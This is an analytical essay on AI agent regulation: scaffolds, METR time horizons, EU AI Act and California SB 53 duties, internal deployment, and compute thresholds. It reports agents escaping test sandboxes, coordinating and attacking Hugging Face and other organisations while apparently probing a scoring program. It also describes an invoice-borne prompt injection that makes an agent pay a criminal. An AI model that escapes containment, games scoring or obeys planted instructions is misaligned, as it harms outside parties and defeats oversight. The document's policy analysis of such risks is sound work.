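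Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared one general scaffold with others designed for a particular test, and they warn that the specialised ones may not work as well elsewhere. The three scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* are all general coding tools. Gundlach and colleagues also measured performance at a given price, and scaffolds seem to affect cost much more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold changed tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but success rates by no more than eight percentage points.

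METR (2026) made a similar check, because users of its estimates of task length suspected that commercial products would do much better than its scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of random resamplings of the results, about what we would expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5 per cent. The comparison may understate the commercial products, because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks allow no human help.

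A scaffold can still make a large difference when it supplies something the model lacks. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4 per cent with a basic scaffold, 48.1 per cent in Claude Code and 61.7 per cent in an agent from Latch, a biology software company. The gains came mainly on tasks with many steps. An evaluator who tests a model for dangerous biological capabilities with only a general scaffold could therefore substantially underestimate them.

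Scaffolds can also change which model looks most capable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific research but only 0.15 on a test of using websites, although the second figure is very uncertain. A regulator who wants to know which models deserve attention would have to test them with several scaffolds.

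### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has an agent try each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ horizon)^b)

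The horizon is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b is a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the agent should complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour ones. METR (2026) published these estimates in January, after enlarging its set of tasks:

| Model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
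|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 3 to 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since the start of 2024. METR later estimated the horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

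These results bear on whether the model is the right unit to regulate. METR measures agents rather than bare models, but it uses simple scaffolds throughout. The time horizon grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and replacing METR's scaffold with a commercial one made no clear difference. So for this kind of work, most of the progress came from the models.

METR warns against reading the recent values too precisely. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The January set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and had to estimate the rest. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent and affected older ones less.

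People also misunderstand the horizon. A main author of the method wrote in a METR note that it isn't the length of time for which an AI can work independently. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and its human testers lack the background an employee would have. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so the even chance of success is an average across tasks and doesn't apply to many individual ones.

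Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

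In November 2026 METR published a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The agents did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

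### What developers disclose

If risk depends on the whole system, someone has to test all of it. Staufer and colleagues looked for public evidence of such testing for the 30 agents in their index, as of the end of 2025. They checked eight kinds of safety information for each agent, 240 items in all, and found nothing public for 135. They found no public results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no public information about testing by outsiders for 23.

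Only four products had a published safety assessment of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of all four also train the underlying model. Claude Code was the only product with all eight kinds of information. Business software had the largest gaps, with 66 per cent of the items missing. Developers published more about performance, with ability test scores available for nine agents.

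These counts don't show how much testing took place, because a company may test its product thoroughly and publish nothing. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers responded with substantive comments. A customer or regulator who relies on public documents would still know little about most of these agents.

People who deal with an agent from the outside often have even less information. For 21 of the agents, the index found no sign that they tell people by default that they are AI. Six agents present themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that websites can verify where they came from. Without such signatures, it is hard to prove afterwards which agent did what.

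### The bill-paying agent under EU law

The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an agent is legally a system, so when a company builds an agent on another firm's model, the Act covers both the model and the agent. The model's developer has duties for the model, the company that builds the agent has duties as the provider of a system, and a business that uses the agent is its deployer.

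In the example, the model's developer has to give the bookkeeping company documentation about what the model can do and where it fails. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer has extra duties, but these concern large-scale risks, not a theft from one small business. The developer might not learn of the theft, since it sees only the text that passes through its model.

The bookkeeping company doesn't become the model's provider, because the Commission's one-third rule applies to further training and writing a scaffold uses no training compute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the trained parameters as the model, so a program that only retrieves documents for the model is part of the system.

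The Act treats a system as high-risk only if it has a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or is a safety part of certain products. Paying bills isn't on the list, so the bookkeeping company, as provider, doesn't have the extensive duties that come with a high-risk system, including risk management, record-keeping and a design that lets people oversee it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The company's main remaining duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, for example when the agent writes to a supplier.

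Now suppose a criminal sends an invoice with hidden instructions, and the agent transfers €20,000 to the criminal's account.

| Step that could have prevented the loss | Who could have taken it | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore instructions in documents | Model developer | None specific to this case |
| Test the finished agent against hidden instructions | Bookkeeping company | Only if the agent is high-risk |
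| Limit payments or require approval | Bookkeeping company and customer | Only if the agent is high-risk |
| Watch what the agent does | Customer | Only if the agent is high-risk and the customer uses it professionally |

The theft is still a crime, and the courts can use contract, payment and data protection law to decide who bears the loss. This fits Chesterman's point that existing law covers most of what people do with AI. But the AI Act did not require anyone to decide in advance whether the agent should be able to send €20,000 without approval.

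A small change in use can alter these duties. Suppose the customer, a café owner, tells the agent to rank the job applications in the same inbox. The Act lists recruitment as high-risk, and under Article 25 a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. A single instruction could give the café duties that were written for software companies. If the bookkeeping company had advertised the agent for any office work, it might already have had those duties itself.

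*Mind The Gap* (2026) treats this dependence on intended purpose as a basic flaw in the Act, because agents take steps that nobody planned. A business that downloads an open-weight model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database becomes the provider of a new system as well as its deployer. The paper argues that the distinction between the two roles then collapses, but this goes too far, since the Act allows one company to hold both. In practice, such a business may not know that it has become a provider, and may lack the information it needs to carry out a provider's duties. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between model developers, system builders and users.

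### Two supervisors for one agent

The EU amended the Act in 2026 partly to simplify enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025) describes the Commission's November 2025 plan, under which the Commission's AI Office would supervise both a general-purpose model and a system built on it if the same company developed them. The amendments took effect in July 2026. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the AI Office's exclusive responsibility also covers systems built by another company in the same group and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

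The AI Office can therefore examine the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent together, inspect the provider's premises and interview people there. For the bill-paying agent, it supervises only the model, and a national authority supervises the rest. If that agent fails because the model and the scaffold work badly together, each authority may see only part of the problem. The bookkeeping company can complain to the AI Office if the model's developer withholds required documentation, which gives the office one way to learn about problems facing companies that build on the model.

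The amendment changed who checks compliance, but not which agents count as high-risk. The same package postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses until December 2027, so they don't yet apply even to an agent that ranks job applicants. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 29 August 2026.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore has addressed agents more directly. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, for organisations that deploy agents. Under the framework, these organisations should limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, make named people responsible for it, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. The bookkeeping company and its customer could use this advice to prevent the €20,000 loss, because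 it concerns what the agent is permitted to do, not the model itself. But the framework is voluntary, so neither has to follow it.

The US government has concentrated on technical standards. In February 2026, CAISI, its AI testing body, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative covering the security and identity of agents and how they work with each other's software. A shared way to identify agents would help fill one of the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found, since a bank could then tell which agent had sent a payment order and on whose authority. Such standards create no legal duty by themselves, though lawmakers and customers can later require companies to follow them.

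### Testing the model with its tools

Defenders of model-based rules can reply that a regulator can address both the model and the system around it. A law can require the developer to test its model with good tools and scaffolds. The EU has moved in this direction through its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to test models with tools and scaffolds like those they expect people to use. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how the code also clarifies a developer's duty to identify and reduce systemic risks from agents.

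Considerable evidence supports this reply. If METR's simple scaffolds do about as well as commercial ones, a developer can measure most of a model's general ability without predicting every product that others will build. To allow for what it misses, the developer can use the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed, in which safeguards take effect before tests show a dangerous level of ability. Nearly all the agents in the index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so good tests by three developers would cover most of the market. Requiring every business that writes a scaffold to test for large-scale dangers would be far more expensive and would mostly repeat the same work.

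The buffer has to be large where specialised tools matter. A developer that tested Opus 4.5 on biological data only in Claude Code would have missed the 14 points that Latch's agent added. Someone may also build such a tool after testing ends, so a single assessment before release isn't enough. A developer can repeat its tests when much better scaffolds appear, but it can't restrict the model in response if it has already published the weights.

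Better tests of a model don't reveal harm that depends on the permissions it is later given. A developer can measure how often its model follows hidden instructions, but it can't know whether a customer will connect the model to a calendar or to a bank account. Even a very low failure rate may be too high for an agent that can empty the account. The business that connects the account and the bank that holds it both know that the agent has this access.

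Lawmakers could therefore keep the duty to test for dangerous abilities with the model's developer and attach a separate duty to the permissions an agent is given. For instance, they might require spending limits and a record of every action for any agent that can move a customer's money, whichever model it uses. In this case, the duty would be easy to check because the bank has to authorise the connection before the agent can pay anyone.

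## Risks that arise before release

Limits on an agent's permissions protect its customers and the people it deals with, but developers also run agents themselves, often months before anyone else can use them. Many AI rules barely cover this period because they take effect only when a developer puts a model on the market or gives outsiders access to it.

### Why rules start at release

A toaster design with faulty wiring can burn a few workers in the factory, but it can start fires in thousands of kitchens once it is sold. Product law therefore concentrates on the moment of sale. Kwon and Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that the first laws on frontier AI inherited this approach.

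Tying rules to a model's release suited chatbots. A model that only writes text can't defraud anyone until a fraudster uses it, and before release only the developer's staff can use it. A release also has a date and usually a fixed version, so a regulator knows what to test and when to ask for the results. After release, customers, researchers and reporters find faults that the developer missed.

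Once a developer connects an AI agent to a network, the agent can damage other people's computers, whether or not it is for sale. Laboratory viruses pose a similar risk, and scientists must contain them long before anyone sells a vaccine. Regulators of other dangerous work don't wait for a sale before they step in. The United States keeps government inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit their plans for clinical trials before the trials begin.

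Developers also use their models for daily work before releasing them, which Kwon and Casper call internal deployment. They report that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training runs. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. A rule that applies only from release does not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use.

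### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. An independent investigation by METR, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

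On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. According to the Anadolu Agency, the breaches went back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had misconfigured a test, which gave the model real internet access in what should have been a simulation.

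In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations had also lost control of agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that agents had attacked European, Australian and American websites.

### What the AI Act required

Two provisions of the EU AI Act seem to conflict over risks that arise before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is put on the market or into service. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that this puts such tests beyond the Act's reach. But Article 55 (as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models.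 Providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and recital 115 says that this includes incidents caused by a model's development.

The two provisions are compatible if the exclusion ends once a model is on the market. Opus 4.7 was on sale by the time Anthropic disclosed the breaches, so on this reading the Act covered any tests run after its release. The internal model is a harder case. If Anthropic made it by further training a released model, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as one model that was already on the market. If it came from a new pre-training run, Anthropic could argue that the Act didn't yet apply.

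Internal use might also bring a model under the Act. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but general-purpose models only once they are placed on the market. Under a recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. An agent that writes code for the developer's staff would probably qualify if it has a link to the EU, such as employees there who use it. Pistillo finds this argument fairly persuasive but considers the question open. The recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

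Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. To judge how narrow this exemption is, Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that comparison, a model trained with a hidden fault so that researchers can study it would be exempt, while an agent that helps to train the next commercial model would not. Pistillo warns that the comparison is limited, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

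The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is clearer. In its safety chapter, signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They run lighter tests at chosen points, such as when a model gains new tools, and a full assessment before release. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Kwon and Casper note that serious cybersecurity breaches count even if the model is never released. If the period began on 20 July, OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack by 4 August at the latest.

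The attacks on Australian sites are harder to classify, because Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level". If an agent read patients' files on an Australian server, the harm would occur outside the EU. But the same agent could read patients' files in Europe, and signatories have to review their safety framework after a near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable.

These duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Hugging Face attack happened three weeks before that date.

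### What California required

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025), explicitly mentions internal use. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. These duties applied to OpenAI and Anthropic throughout the period, assuming they had trained models with more than 10^26 operations.

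The duty to report incidents is much narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways. On the published facts, the Hugging Face attack fits at most one of them.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights or alters them without permission, and a person dies or is injured | No reported injury |
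| A catastrophic risk causes harm (the law defines such risks by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No reported harm on this scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Debatable |

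The last definition excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion may not apply to OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking. However, it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or used a channel that it had not secured. Anthropic's breaches fit the definitions even less well if a mistake in the setup gave the models their internet access. An agent that only read patients' files would fall outside all four definitions unless it had deceived its developer.

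Legislators chose this narrow scope. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the law, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation isn't deployment, so Anthropic didn't have to publish a transparency report before Irregular tested an unreleased model. The companies may have described the incidents in their quarterly summaries, but those are confidential.

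### What the regulators did

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission documents voluntarily. According to Constantin, Euronews reported that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions Virkkunen described in October covered security, outside testing and monitoring, including whether models run in environments they can't escape from.

On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. It also asked what the companies had since changed in their safety practices, and about reports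 that the newest models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, though perhaps not until January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Virkkunen also said that several American states were investigating.

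Officials seem to have two legal theories. One official told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. This gives the Commission a reason to ask about the attack. But if the Act applies only after an escape, it can't require a developer to secure the test environment beforehand. Bloomberg's sources describe the incidents as a possible failure to assess risks during internal research. This second theory fits the word "development" in Article 55 better and would make the duty apply before a model escapes, but no court has ruled on it.

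### Starting earlier

Some duties already begin before release. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started to train a frontier model, and in the EU a developer's duty to notify the Commission depends on planned compute. A government could add duties at the start of training, such as securing the weights. But at that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do, and some training runs fail, so such a rule would produce many false alarms. A false alarm is a small burden if the developer only has to give notice, but a large one if it must wait for permission.

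Kwon and Casper examine ways to start duties at internal use rather than at release. Duties could begin when a system does work the company relies on, gains access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These triggers describe the dangerous cases well, but regulators would depend on the company to report them. A threshold for the inference compute a company uses on an unreleased model would be easier to verify. However, it could apply to a million harmless spelling checks and miss a short session in which an agent has access to the company's whole network.

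The cost of assessing internal models is a serious objection because the models keep changing. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. Assessing every change could slow useful research, while a quarterly report is soon out of date. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies could keep continuous records for regulators to inspect. They also note that developers already do similar safety work for the models they sell. Requiring that work earlier would mostly mean paying for it sooner, but the costs would be new for models that a company never intends to sell.

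Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, since a government file on unreleased models would interest competitors and foreign spies. California therefore restricts access to the summaries and exempts them from public-records requests. But a regulator that sees only a summary can't check whether it is accurate. Governments could require the underlying test results, since banking and nuclear inspectors already handle confidential information routinely, but they would need to hire people who can understand the results and protect the files.

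A regulator also has to know that a model exists before it can ask about it. New York's RAISE Act, which WXXI News reports will take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to register with the state but not to list their internal models. SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns. Uuk reports that several civil society groups want the EU to be able to verify developers' declarations itself. Even honest declarations can be incomplete. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

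A rule that takes effect when a developer starts using a model internally could also come too late for incidents like these. They happened during tests of hacking ability, which a developer needs to run before it can decide whether a model is safe for its own staff. If the law requires such tests earlier, there will be more of them. Lawmakers could therefore require anyone who tests an agent with strong hacking skills to show first that it can't reach outside systems and that somebody will be watching it. This duty would apply to Irregular as well as Anthropic, and to both released and unreleased models. It would cover far fewer events than a rule for all internal use.

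### Release as one trigger among several

Release is still a good trigger for duties concerned with what users do, and for open-weight models it is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse. But it is a poor trigger for duties to contain an agent, which can escape before release or during a test long afterwards. Even before the incidents, the EU had included "development" in Article 55 in 2024 and California had included internal use in SB 53 in 2025, so neither relied on release alone.

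These cases therefore give limited support to the pacing objection. Lawmakers had anticipated the problem, but the EU left the limits of its testing exclusion unclear and California defined incidents narrowly. Both could fix this by amendment. Verification will be harder to fix because, unlike a public release, a company's internal use of a model is often visible only to the company. In July, even OpenAI took a week after the attack to find out what its agents had done.

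## How the legal compute thresholds performed

Outsiders know enough about released models to roughly test the main compute thresholds, though they know far less about the models companies keep for internal use. A threshold can err by missing a model close to the frontier or by flagging one that isn't. The drafters of the EU AI Act wanted to single out models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read strictly, that covers only one or two models at a time, so a fairer test includes any model within about six months of the best. At the recent pace of progress, the best models gain about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in six months.

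### Twelve models and two thresholds

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. For GPT-4, Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. They also note that large training runs usually last two to four months, and that chips typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of their top speed. Three months at 40 per cent gives

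25,000 chips × (3.1 × 10^14 operations per second) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 operations

The lowest values give about 8 × 10^24 and the highest about 5 × 10^25, so GPT-4 was probably above the EU's threshold.

In the table, "calculated" figures are based on the developer's published model size and token count, and dashes mark missing scores. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI. The scores on GPQA Diamond, the test of doctoral-level science questions, come from Epoch AI for OpenAI's models and from DeepSeek for the others, so small differences mean little.

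| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | GPQA Diamond (%) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.4 × 10^25 (estimate) | 126 | – | Probably | No |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Not known | – | 48 | Not known | Not known |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 (calculated) | – | 51 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 (calculated) | – | 59 | No | No |
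| o1 | December 2024 | Not known | – | 77 | Not known | Not known |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.4 to 3.9 × 10^24 (estimate) | – | 72 | No | No |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Over 10^26 (estimate) | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not known | 150 | – | Not known | Not known |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not known | 153.5 | – | Not known | Not known |
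| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 (estimate) | 148 | – | Probably not | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Not known | 151.6 | – | Not known | Not known |

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example of a model that the thresholds missed. It roughly matched o1 within weeks of o1's full release, with less than two-fifths of the 10^25 FLOP that would have brought it under the EU's stricter rules. Even the higher estimate of R1's training compute would have to be 2.5 times too low for the model to cross that threshold. Erben and colleagues cite research in which the two usual ways of estimating training compute differed by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders had to guess some of the inputs.

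Kimi K2.5 is a less certain case, because it would be above the threshold if its compute estimate were too low by a factor of 1.7. If the estimate is right, Moonshot trained a model that scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute. K2.5 was 5.5 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, or about five months of progress, so it counts as a miss under the six-month standard. DeepSeek-V3 does not count as a miss. It beat GPT-4o on the science questions but was 18 points behind o1, so leaving it out was defensible.

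The thresholds had the opposite fault with GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models were at or near the frontier when they were released, so it was right to cover them. But a model's operation count never falls, so a fixed threshold keeps covering it as it ages. Six months after its release, Llama trailed R1 by about 20 points on GPQA Diamond. Meta's duties for it under the AI Act begin only in August 2027, when the model will be three years old.

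Among the seven models with a compute figure, the 10^25 threshold missed two capable ones and still covers two outdated ones. Seven models are too few to estimate an error rate, and they aren't a random sample. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish enough for others to work out their models' training compute, while OpenAI and Google mostly don't, so a miss among closed models would go unnoticed. Both known misses come from Chinese companies that had trouble buying chips and so had unusually good reasons to use less compute. The evidence is thinnest for 2026, because there are no comparable figures for Kimi K2.6 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

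The Commission could run a much better test than this one, because developers have to send it their own counts.

### Would another number have worked better?

A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have covered both R1 and K2.5, but also DeepSeek-V3, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (about 3.5 × 10^24) and the much weaker Falcon 180B from 2023 (3.8 × 10^24). The estimated range for R1, 3.4 to 3.9 × 10^24, includes the figures for Qwen2.5 and Falcon, so no single threshold would reliably cover R1 and exclude Falcon.

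Adding a date to a lower threshold would help exclude older systems. Erben and colleagues mention that such a threshold might need a condition on when a company developed the model. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 for models released since the start of 2025 would cover R1 and K2.5 but not Falcon, GPT-4 or the original Llama 3.1. The date would need regular updating too, and the rule would still cover many recent models of no particular interest.

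Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, would have exempted GPT-4 and Llama from the stricter rules, but it might also have exempted much better models. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 7 × 10^25 by the estimate above. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would have left out most of the leading models up to the autumn of 2025. California and New York use that figure, although in California a single model above it makes a company a frontier developer.

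Erben and colleagues warned that companies might keep their existing base models and improve their abilities through post-training that added little compute. They thought this would make compute thresholds useless as a preventive tool, and that sharply lowering the thresholds would overwhelm regulators without reliably identifying frontier models. In 2025 they saw no sign of this shift. R1 and GPT-5 now look like partial examples, though companies have since used much more compute for reasoning training, which raises the totals again.

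### Two reasons to change the number, in opposite directions

EU negotiators reached their final agreement on the Act in December 2023. The Commission could reasonably have wanted the threshold to keep marking the level of ability that 10^25 operations produced then, or to keep its original ratio to the compute used in the largest training runs. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, the first aim would require lowering the threshold sixteenfold by December 2026, to about 6 × 10^23. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, the second aim would require raising the threshold 125-fold, to about 1.3 × 10^27, which is more than twice the largest run known in mid-2026. The two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,000.

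Erben and colleagues, whose study the Commission's research service published without adopting its views, mainly want the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, and they advise aiming for the top 10 to 20. A regulator has a limited number of people who can assess a model properly, and if the threshold covers hundreds of models, those people will spend most of their time on ones that matter little. They also argue that an ability that is dangerous when it first appears may be less dangerous once defenders have it too, which is another reason to stop covering models that have only older levels of ability.

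They accept that smaller models will gradually gain abilities that once required enormous training runs, but they would deal with this mainly through other legal tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort. Their proposal therefore depends heavily on those tools working.

Regulators who review a threshold every six months have to plan ahead, because frontier training runs roughly double in size over that time. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect the next threshold to fall. A training run takes two to six months, and a company shouldn't discover halfway through that it has new duties. Regulators could also tie the threshold to the general growth trend instead of the largest known runs, because the trend is harder for one company to influence. The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, while its body leans towards a permanent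 expert office that could act at any time, though all of these arrangements depend on someone actually changing the threshold.

### What the Commission did

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal news summary published a month after R1, listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermined compute thresholds. It also described the European Commission as short of resources. In March 2025 the Commission explained that it could change the threshold or add others through a delegated act, which lets it amend specified parts of a law by itself. Parliament and the EU's governments can block such an act, but they normally have only three months to object, a period that can be extended by three more.

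European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the legal news service Out-Law that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said that the threshold should change over time and be used alongside tests of models' capabilities. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* pointed out that his first observation supported raising the threshold and his second supported lowering it. Raising it would also suit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, at a time when the American government was attacking European technology rules.

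Most of the pressure that followed was to raise the threshold. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called 10^25 too blunt and asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act setting the threshold at 10^26. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article for the regulatory news service MLex. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter out of its wider simplification package.

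No amendment followed. In February 2026, an internal list of the Commission's priorities leaked to MLex. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold as a priority. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk were among the items the Commission had moved down the list. LexisNexis noted that this did not necessarily rule out adopting them that year.

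Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by 9 April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. In its FAQ later that month, the Commission still gave the threshold as 10^25 and said it would adjust the figure when necessary.

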